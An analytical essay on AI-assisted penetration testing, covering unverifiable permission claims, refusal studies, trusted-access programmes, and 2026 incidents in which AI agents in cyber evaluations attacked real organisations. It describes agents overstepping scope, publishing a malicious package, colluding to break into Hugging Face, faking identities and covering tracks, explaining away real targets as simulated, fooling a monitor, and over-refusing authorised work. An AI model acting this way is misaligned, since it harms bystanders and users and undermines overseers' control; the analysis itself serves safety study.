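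Doubts about whether an agent could do this kind of work are less convincing now that newer models have completed harder simulated attacks without human help. Those results do not prove what happened in 2025. But the claim that the operators misled the model is among the more believable parts of the story, because it requires only that the model accepted a false description of the job, and models cannot check such descriptions.

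### What a costless claim is worth

Petrie and the operators of GTG-1002 would describe their work to a model in nearly the same words, although only her description would be true. If 90% of testers and 90% of attackers say they have permission, the likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule, odds of 99 to 1 in favour of legitimacy are still 99 to 1 after the claim. The AI company would therefore learn nothing from such claims, even though 99% of them would be true.

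If a claim of permission has any effect, testers and attackers tend to end up making it at similar rates. Suppose that at first only testers mention permission, and a filter is changed to allow more of the requests that mention it. Attackers soon discover that one extra sentence gets them more help, and they add it. The claim is then no longer reliable evidence of permission, because rewarding it gave attackers a reason to make it.

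Economists call a statement that takes no effort to make and that nobody can check "cheap talk". Such statements can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. If Petrie is running an honest test and tells her agent that it ends on 13 March, the agent can use that date to stay within scope, because she wants it to stop then. But the agent can't use her statements to confirm that the test is honest.

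A credential helps distinguish testers from attackers if attackers find it much harder to obtain. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 sessions are malicious and the rest are permitted tests, and that 60% of testers but only 3% of attackers can show a credential that the AI company has verified with its issuer. Then 59,400 testers and 30 attackers would show one. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 3 = 20, so showing the credential raises the odds that a user is a tester from 99:1 to 1,980:1.

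Most people without the credential would still be honest, with 39,600 testers and 970 attackers, or about 41 testers for every attacker. A company that blocked everyone without the credential would stop 97% of attackers but also 40% of testers. That is far better than a filter could do using wording that both groups use equally often, but it would still block competent testers who lack the credential.

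The credential's value depends heavily on how few attackers could show one. If the share were 30% instead of 3%, the odds would rise only to 198 to 1. Anthropic gives examples of attackers who might pass some checks. One extortionist claimed to have earned genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of their victims. A member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive security role at another. Other attackers used stolen keys to AI services, so their activity appeared under a real customer's name.

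Even an unforgeable credential would show only who Petrie is or what training she has had. She would hold the same credential if she attacked a company that had not given her permission to test its systems.

### How models respond to a stated permission

Although a claim of permission proves nothing, how users describe their purpose can change a model's response. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, asked three leading models to collect files that probably contained passwords and then delete the logs. They gave each model the same request with two different introductions, and all three refused with one and complied with the other. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, described the task as an authorised test in 400 runs with four models and met no lasting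 refusals, but had no comparison runs without that description.

Linder and colleagues propose that models ignore the stated purpose and judge the technical content instead. Their framework considers how much of an attack the model would carry out, how harmful the attack could be, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This would remove the reward for lying, but the model would treat Petrie's exploit like an intruder's even though she is telling the truth, because both contribute equally to a break-in. They therefore suggest giving verified users more access, which again depends on evidence from outside the request.

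A statement of permission may even make a model more likely to refuse an honest user. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from an American competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them. They refused more often when the student mentioned being a defender or having permission.

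| Requests | Refused with such a statement | Refused without one |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Requests with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Campbell and colleagues tested whether claims of permission caused the refusals by removing them from the requests that models had refused. The refusal rate for the whole group of requests fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often make false ones.

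These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. They work out to about 135 of the 2,390 requests containing a statement of this kind, and about ten of those also containing attack vocabulary. The 50.0% therefore represents about five refusals. The rewriting made a difference of about eleven requests, some of which might have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. Campbell and colleagues also labelled the data by keyword, so "our network" counted as a sign of permission. In a sample of 200 responses, their program labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%.

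All three models date from 2024, and the students were defending systems rather than testing them. The study is good evidence that a true statement of permission did not reliably help defenders, but much weaker evidence that the statement hurt them. It cannot show how the newest models would respond to Petrie.

A model can also refuse because it cannot check the claim. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code to test a new login system. Claude Code declined because it could verify neither the user's job nor Wikipedia's consent. That reasoning was correct, but it would also have led Claude Code to refuse a real Wikipedia engineer.

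Models are inconsistent about which tasks they refuse. Jones and colleagues tested eight models on tasks set in government, healthcare, power and transport. In a version with realistic websites, six models refused at most 5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 refused 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of these tasks, although it had refused every task in a simpler version that used real web addresses.

### Working around a refusal

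Testers with permission try to get around an AI's refusals, as attackers do, so an AI company cannot tell them apart by this behavior alone. Goerdat and Schirrmacher (2025), in *Ethical Tensions*, used interviews and digital records to study how AI is changing the work of ethical hackers, who look for weaknesses with permission. One of the five practices they identified as creating ethical tension is "bypassing ethical restrictions".

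This study was qualitative, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Suppose that 60% of attackers and 30% of testers rephrase a request after a refusal. The likelihood ratio would be 2, and the probability that a user who rephrases is malicious would rise from 1% to about 2%. That might justify a closer look at the account, but banning the user would nearly always be a mistake.

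Honest users also have a reason to rephrase their requests. If Campbell and colleagues are right, a student is more likely to get help after deleting a true statement about the competition. A company that treated such rephrasing as suspicious would be penalising people for adapting to its model's mistakes. A contradiction is better evidence of dishonesty than a change of wording. Someone who claims to work for a hospital in one message and for its supplier in the next has probably lied at least once, but someone who replaces "exploit" with "test" may just want an answer.

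### Permission that arises in conversation

A model that doubts a claim can ask questions, but the answers are also text. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five AI assistants that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each assistant to write a test that would tell a real developer from an ordinary user.

Claude refused to set such a test. ChatGPT asked some questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote tests, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers came from published information and general engineering knowledge. When the researchers asked, Qwen and Mistral both said this status gave the user no new access. The experiment was small, but the same mistake would be serious in an agent that acted on its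 own verdict.

A quiz would be an especially poor way to check permission in penetration testing. A model might ask Petrie which services run on Ashby's servers or how its office network is laid out, but an intruder who had spent a week inside the network could answer those questions better than Ashby's IT manager.

An agent can also misread what an honest user has agreed to. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a session in which a model suggested several directions for a test, including one that led to a network outside the scope. When the human tester selected that direction, the model treated the choice as authorisation, although a tester cannot extend a client's consent by choosing from a list. The model went ahead and continued even after identifying the network as outside the original scope.

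### When the model has the facts

The obvious remedy is to give the model reliable information about permission from outside the conversation. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) tests this with 135 pairs of scenarios involving office tasks at a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair have identical requests and documents, but the agent should act in one and refuse in the other, where a user lacks a permission or a document comes from an unverified author. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right.

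Without the information about permissions and authors, the two requests in each pair are identical. A model that acts on that text with probability p passes the pair with probability p × (1 − p), because it must carry out the permitted request and refuse the other. This probability is at most 25%, the pass rate of a model that decides by coin toss. The ten models in the trial passed an average of 5.8% of pairs and carried out both requests in 55%.

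Siu and colleagues then had the harness list the user's permitted actions and label each document with its author and whether the system had verified that author. The pass rate rose to 49%. The models now refused most unauthorised requests, but they still failed to complete 37% of the authorised ones. The reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it.

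Even a perfect check that blocked every unauthorised action would raise the pass rate to only 63%, because it cannot make a model carry out permitted ones. The exact rates may not apply to penetration testing, since the models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier and forwarding a client list is very different from running an exploit. But even if an AI company had telephoned Ashby, confirmed the contract and passed the details to its model, the model might still refuse to run Petrie's exploit.

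## Whether the agent knows what it is attacking

Petrie's agent cannot check her contract, but it can examine the machines it is attacking. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute each found that agents in hacking exercises had attacked real organisations. An agent can do this because it is wrong about whether its target is real or about whether it has permission to attack. Real and simulated targets can each be attacked with or without permission, and all four combinations occur.

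| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Real target | Petrie's agent opens Ashby's live file server | JadePuffer's agent encrypts a company's records |
| Simulated target | A model breaks into a server built for a capture-the-flag exercise | A model in an exercise attacks a simulated company that the rules exclude |

Target awareness is an agent's knowledge of which system it is attacking and whether that system is real. It does not distinguish Petrie's test from a crime. If Petrie's agent works out that the file server is real, it has no reason to stop, because Ashby is paying for a test of its real servers. A criminal's agent may also know exactly what it is attacking. The attackers in Thailand had scripts that named the finance ministry's internal machines. Target awareness matters most when an agent has permission to attack a simulated company and ends up attacking a real one.

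### Anthropic's review

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then searched its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

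All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the model did have internet access, and the prompt set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic had left its cyber classifiers off, as it usually does when it measures what a model can do, but the models had gone through their normal safety training. The models got into organisations' systems by basic means such as weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

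Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the four runs against one company. The fictional target in its exercise had almost the same name as a real business. When the model could not find the flag in the expected place, it found the real company's website and attacked that. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of customer data. In every run, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped because of this.

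Claude Mythos 5 tried to win its exercise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates and because the machines' clocks showed 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. To open an account, it looked for a phone number and then for money to pay for one. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

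The third model was an unreleased research model. The exercise shut down its target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working, so it looked for the flag elsewhere. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop on its own. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model worked on a different exercise and saw different evidence, so the difference in behaviour might have had little to do with the models.

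### Replaying the incidents

In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's systems in January, making seven runs in all. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's researchers restarted the recorded runs of the three original incidents at chosen points, changed the evidence the model saw and counted how often it continued. With Opus 4.7, they could compare the effects of evidence that the company was real and evidence that the attack was forbidden.

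| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In most of the remaining 23%, the model only read pages or data. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that. When asked during the attack whether this was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, and it usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. But when the researchers asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that nobody had, so Opus 4.7 could evidently work out that it lacked permission.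 Yet in the replays, it raised ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

Mythos 5 behaved differently. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described about 1% of its evidence that way. When the researchers added signs of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only a line explicitly stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of replays.

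The research model's decision to stop was mostly luck. When the researchers replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when they replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. Recognising a real target did lead this model to stop, but it rarely concluded from the evidence that the target was real. These results support Anthropic's warning in July against reading too much into the comparison.

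Replays have their own weaknesses. They start in the middle of an attack, so a model may continue partly because its record already shows it attacking. In addition, other AI models did most of the grading. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to employees for at least eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

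### Why realistic tests make real targets harder to recognise

Companies test hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are practice networks with invented companies, employees and documents. A range has to look real, or success on it would be a poor predictor of success against an actual company. Obvious fakes could also let a model detect that it is being evaluated, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness in a review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the test and still be dangerous. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness more deeply.

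The more closely a test range imitates real systems, the less evidence a model has for telling them apart, and a perfect imitation would leave it with none. In Anthropic's July review, about one run in 23,500 hit a real organisation. Suppose that a model starts from those odds and sees a sign that is three times as common on real systems as on a range. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the target is real rise only to 3 to 23,500, so the model would be right to give the sign little weight. Ten independent signs of that strength would multiply the starting odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, making the target more likely real than not, at about 2.5 to 1. If the builders improved the range until each sign was only 1.5 times as common on real systems, ten signs would multiply the starting odds by about 58, to only about 1 to 400.

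These starting odds are rough, since most of the 141,006 runs presumably never left their test network. But the example also shows that Mythos 5 went wrong by explaining away each sign separately instead of weighing them together. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. The research model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, which had the same effect because no page, however real it looked, could count against that theory. The theory should have started with a very low probability, because hardly anyone would build a copy of the whole internet for one exercise.

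Training may make the problem worse. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which it thinks may lead its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or program was simulated. The model was right about that, but it was learning in an environment where the excuse was always true.

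An agent that cannot tell whether its target is real can still decide whether to go on. If p is the probability that the target is real, continuing makes sense only when

(1 − p) × benefit if simulated > p × harm if real

At one point in the replays, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target belonged to a real third party, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less, and continued. Even at 1%, continuing is wrong if the harm would be more than 99 times the benefit. Sending malicious software to strangers is surely more than 99 times as bad as failing an exercise, so the model should have stopped based on its own estimates.

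A model that applied this rule strictly would also give up on many good cyber ranges, since it could rarely be 99.9% sure that they were fake. The simplest remedy is for the prompt to list the machines that belong to the exercise, so that the model doesn't have to estimate how likely they are to be fake. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said what was in scope.

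### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had clear instructions. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a specified weakness in a program, and the instructions said that any other approach would count as a failure. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

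These agents knew what they were attacking. According to Wijk and colleagues, they realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined in because they expected the attack to help the other agents on the board, whom they were generally inclined to assist. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

The accounts differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many were already confident that their own task was impossible. A summary by Greenblatt (2026) also lists the search for solutions, but as a less common reason. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They did not submit them because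 they believed the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Their important mistake was about the scorer, so knowing more about Hugging Face would not have corrected it.

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. Every model in OpenAI's tests has failed the same 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to end up on the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

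The intrusion looked like an attack to Hugging Face, which reported it to the police. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it thought the intruder's software was built on a harness for security research, but it did not know which model the software used or who was running it. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July. Hugging Face had to replace the same credentials and rebuild the same machines whether or not anyone had intended the attack.

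The independent investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read. That bias would tend to make the agents look more innocent, so it is unlikely to have produced the finding that the agents knew they were out of scope.

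### The British institute's incident

The AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own case on 28 July and published it in early August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs that compared two cyber ranges using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

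In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. A mistaken belief that they were offline therefore cannot explain their behavior, though it might explain that of Anthropic's models. But the agents may still have thought the people they met online were part of the exercise. AISI says that its evidence on this is mixed and that it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent's attempt to cover its tracks does not settle whether it knew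 the maintainer was real, because it would have had the same reason to deceive a character in the exercise.

An error in some prompts made the task appear unsolvable to some agents within its intended scope. Other agents had everything they needed and still went outside that scope. AISI had not told any of the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

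### Were these mainly operational failures?

In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents more on the harness and on "operational failure" than on poor alignment, meaning a model's failure to behave as its developers intend. Several facts support this view. A properly closed network would have prevented every incident. The prompt gave the models false information and set no scope. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the command for ending the exercise did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. In replays where researchers gave the research model a proper way to abandon its task, it did so every time, within four turns of losing its target.

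Reactions to the AISI case assign the blame in both ways. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, said it was the institute "who accidentally attacked other companies". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the agents' conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the person who made it never wanted. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious incidents and how training produced them.

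In September, Anthropic criticized its own July view, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed when its only evidence was what they said. It revised its explanation, attributing the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

In one experiment that bears directly on the dispute, researchers started other models from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined every time to take the next step, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. All of them had the same faulty set-up and the same record, so the difference came from the models. The newer models did not do better in every case, since Opus 5 almost always continued when given the research model's record.

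Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, 82% of the time. The figure was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The models did such things only when they said at least part of the situation was fake. This time they were correct, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the models would do to a real company. They are better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behavior.

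Part of the reason was Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of them using environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision the company now considers a mistake.

The evidence suggests that the models' behaviour caused the harm, which the open network made possible. "Operational failure" fairly describes the run in which the model kept trying to quit, but it is a poor description of Mythos 5's search for a way to publish its package. It fits the Hugging Face attack least, because those agents broke through controls meant to contain them and knew that they were out of scope. Even there, the set-up mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside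 an ExploitGym task when run with the harness and instructions it supplies with its commercial coding agent.

### What better awareness would change

An agent better at recognising real systems would cause fewer accidents in testing. This ability would have helped the research model most, since it reliably stopped once it concluded that the company was real. It would not have helped Opus 4.7, which already knew its target was real, or the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

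A rule that agents may attack only simulated targets would do little for Petrie either. Everything on her list is real, so an agent that followed the rule could not do her job. Criminals could also get around the rule by lying. The operators of GTG-1002 told their model that it was helping with a permitted test, and they could just as easily have told it that the victims were part of a game.

An agent's false belief about its target can also mislead the software that supervises the agent. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when its input included the model's reasoning, which repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results. A monitor should give very little weight to an agent's statement that its target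 is fake, especially since an attacker can get the agent to say this.

In permitted tests, knowing the scope is more useful to an agent than knowing whether a target is real. Petrie's agent only needs to see that the payroll service's address is not on Ashby's list. Opus 4.7 responded well to this kind of information in the replays, but stating it once at the start of a long test may not be enough. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier. Petrie's harness could therefore repeat the list before the agent moves to a new machine, and it should include a working command for giving up and reporting a problem. Both are easy to add, although a network that blocks every address not on the list would not depend on the agent's judgement at all.

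Warnings on the target are a less reliable guide. The notice that deterred Opus 4.7 was on the attacked company's own system, and many companies display similar warnings against unauthorised access on their login pages. If Ashby displayed one, it would be meant for intruders, but an agent that obeyed every such notice would abandon Petrie's test at the first login page. To continue, the agent would have to know that her permission overrides the notice, and it cannot confirm that permission by examining the machine.

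An attacker can also give an agent a list of targets. An agent that kept to the list and recognised every machine on it would be less likely to hit bystanders and more likely to hit the intended victim.

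## Access by checking who the user is

The AI company behind Petrie's agent cannot see whether Ashby has agreed to a test, but it can find out who Petrie is, where she works and whether her firm has tested other clients. Anthropic and OpenAI both collect this information through trusted access programmes, in which they relax their cyber safeguards for vetted users. Petrie has good reason to apply because, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on generally available models block most cyber work.

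### One firm's application

Petrie's firm would need the Red Team tier of Anthropic's programme, which covers permitted penetration testing. Ashby does not have to apply, because Anthropic wants the firm that does the testing to apply. An administrator of the firm's account submits one application for all its staff, giving the firm's legal name, address, registration number and a description of its work.

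The firm then has to show that it is a testing firm. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for applicants, lists the evidence Anthropic accepts. An established firm needs only one item, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public register. An intruder can paste a forged letter into a prompt in seconds, but altering an accreditation body's register would be much harder.

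If Anthropic approves the firm, the administrator switches on the relaxed safeguards for a particular group of users. The relaxed safeguards apply only to the account named in the approval. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a customer under an earlier version of the scheme, said that a team with several accounts had to apply separately for each.

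Petrie still could not start work at Ashby. By default, approval covers the firm's own systems and independent bug bounty work. Testing a client's network requires a second approval, usually for a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without this approval.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks and on managed services in about one week. If the two reviews ran one after the other, they would take about three weeks. Anthropic also warns that high demand is currently making Red Team reviews take longer. Petrie's test at Ashby lasts only twelve days, so her firm should apply well before it has a client waiting.

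Once Petrie is working, Anthropic relies more on monitoring and less on blocking. It keeps the firm's data to look for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. If it sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw the firm's access at any time, at its sole discretion. However, a reviewer may not see the evidence until after the damage is done.

### Anthropic's three tiers

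Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two schemes. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to its Mythos models, and the original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic merged them into one programme with three tiers, all of which now include access to Mythos.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
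| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming weaknesses | Permitted penetration tests, red-team exercises, exploit development | Permitted tests of critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Proof required | Identity and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work that the Red Team tier does not allow |
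| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every administrator of the account counts towards the user limit, and a firm that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within it. Red Team applicants must also formally state that they use company-controlled devices, control outgoing network traffic, carry out background checks and use phishing-resistant logins, which a fake website cannot capture. This part of the process still depends on the applicant's word.

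Everyone in the programme must accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. For now, details of Ashby's weaknesses would probably remain on Anthropic's computers after Petrie's test, and Ashby might reasonably want the rules of engagement to mention that.

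### OpenAI's scheme since February

OpenAI started earlier, with a pilot in February 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might want to repair the code or break into a system that runs it. OpenAI hoped that checking identities would let it block fewer honest users.

In April OpenAI added further tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, trained to refuse fewer security tasks. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. In June OpenAI began letting selected security companies use its models in products and services for their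 customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current tiers in August: Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing and research. OpenAI has since removed its newest models from Blue. The table summarizes OpenAI's current help page, and "reduced" means that the model refuses less security work.

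| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, after a separate approval |

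An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets no extra help from GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI launched the two tiers, it described both as open to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although a few have it as an exception.

OpenAI is less specific than Anthropic about the proof it wants. It may ask about an organisation's security work, its plans for the models and its identity, but it publishes no list of qualifying certificates and no maximum number of users. Administrators choose who gets access. Daybreak is off by default, so users generally have to switch it on for a request. Approval does not include zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no record of a customer's requests. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell access or build it into something that outsiders use.

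These terms leave Petrie's position slightly unclear. She may use Daybreak on systems she is explicitly authorised to test, which seem to include Ashby's. But OpenAI also restricts it to "approved internal use" and directs companies with external services to its partner programme. She would be wise to get OpenAI's answer in writing before she starts.

The newest model in the scheme is GPT-6 Cyber, from 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says it was trained to find and confirm vulnerabilities while staying within the scope researchers set. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to worry about what its agents would do for honest customers, as well as about dishonest customers.

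### The same request at different levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how approving a user changes the model's response. The request was for a demonstration exploit for a published weakness in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. With the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, either the conversation was flagged as a possible risk or the model declined and offered harmless help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For an approved user, GPT-5.5 built a deliberately vulnerable practice server, wrote the exploit and tested it there.

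The second request was to try the exploit on a live server at a given address. GPT-5.5 declined even for the approved user and offered to help check systems the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer people could use, wrote a program for attacking the live address and reported that it had used the program to break into the practice server.

Neither request mentions a client, a contract or permission. The answers differ because the accounts have different access levels, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was given no more evidence than ordinary GPT-5.5 that the live server's owner had consented. OpenAI's flag message also told users who disagreed with the flag to try rephrasing their request, so the company can hardly treat rephrasing as a sign of bad intentions.

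In August, OpenAI published figures for a larger set of advanced requests, covering subjects such as combining several exploits, bypassing logins and gaining administrator rights.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without approval | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

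Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised the rate by only half a percentage point because OpenAI has also trained the model itself to refuse this kind of work. The test did not focus on malware analysis or code repair, so the figure does not show how well Blue serves people who do those jobs. For Petrie, however, the difference between the tiers is very large.

GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier cyber model for approved users, failed to complete more than two in five of these requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that researchers had objected to its persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

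OpenAI wrote the test, and a model scores well by completing requests, regardless of who sends them. The model that scored 95.0% is therefore as useful to someone who has stolen Petrie's account as to Petrie.

Much of the benefit of Red is that its models refuse fewer requests. OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber received extra training in exploit development and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, but Sol did better on one that involved finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. An attacker who got past an ordinary model's refusals would probably have access to much of the capability that OpenAI offers Red members.

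### From techniques towards effects

Anthropic forbids some work no matter how well it knows the user, and its published list of that work has changed. Before October, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed mass data exfiltration and developing ransomware code as examples of activities that are almost always malicious. Approved users could not unlock either one.

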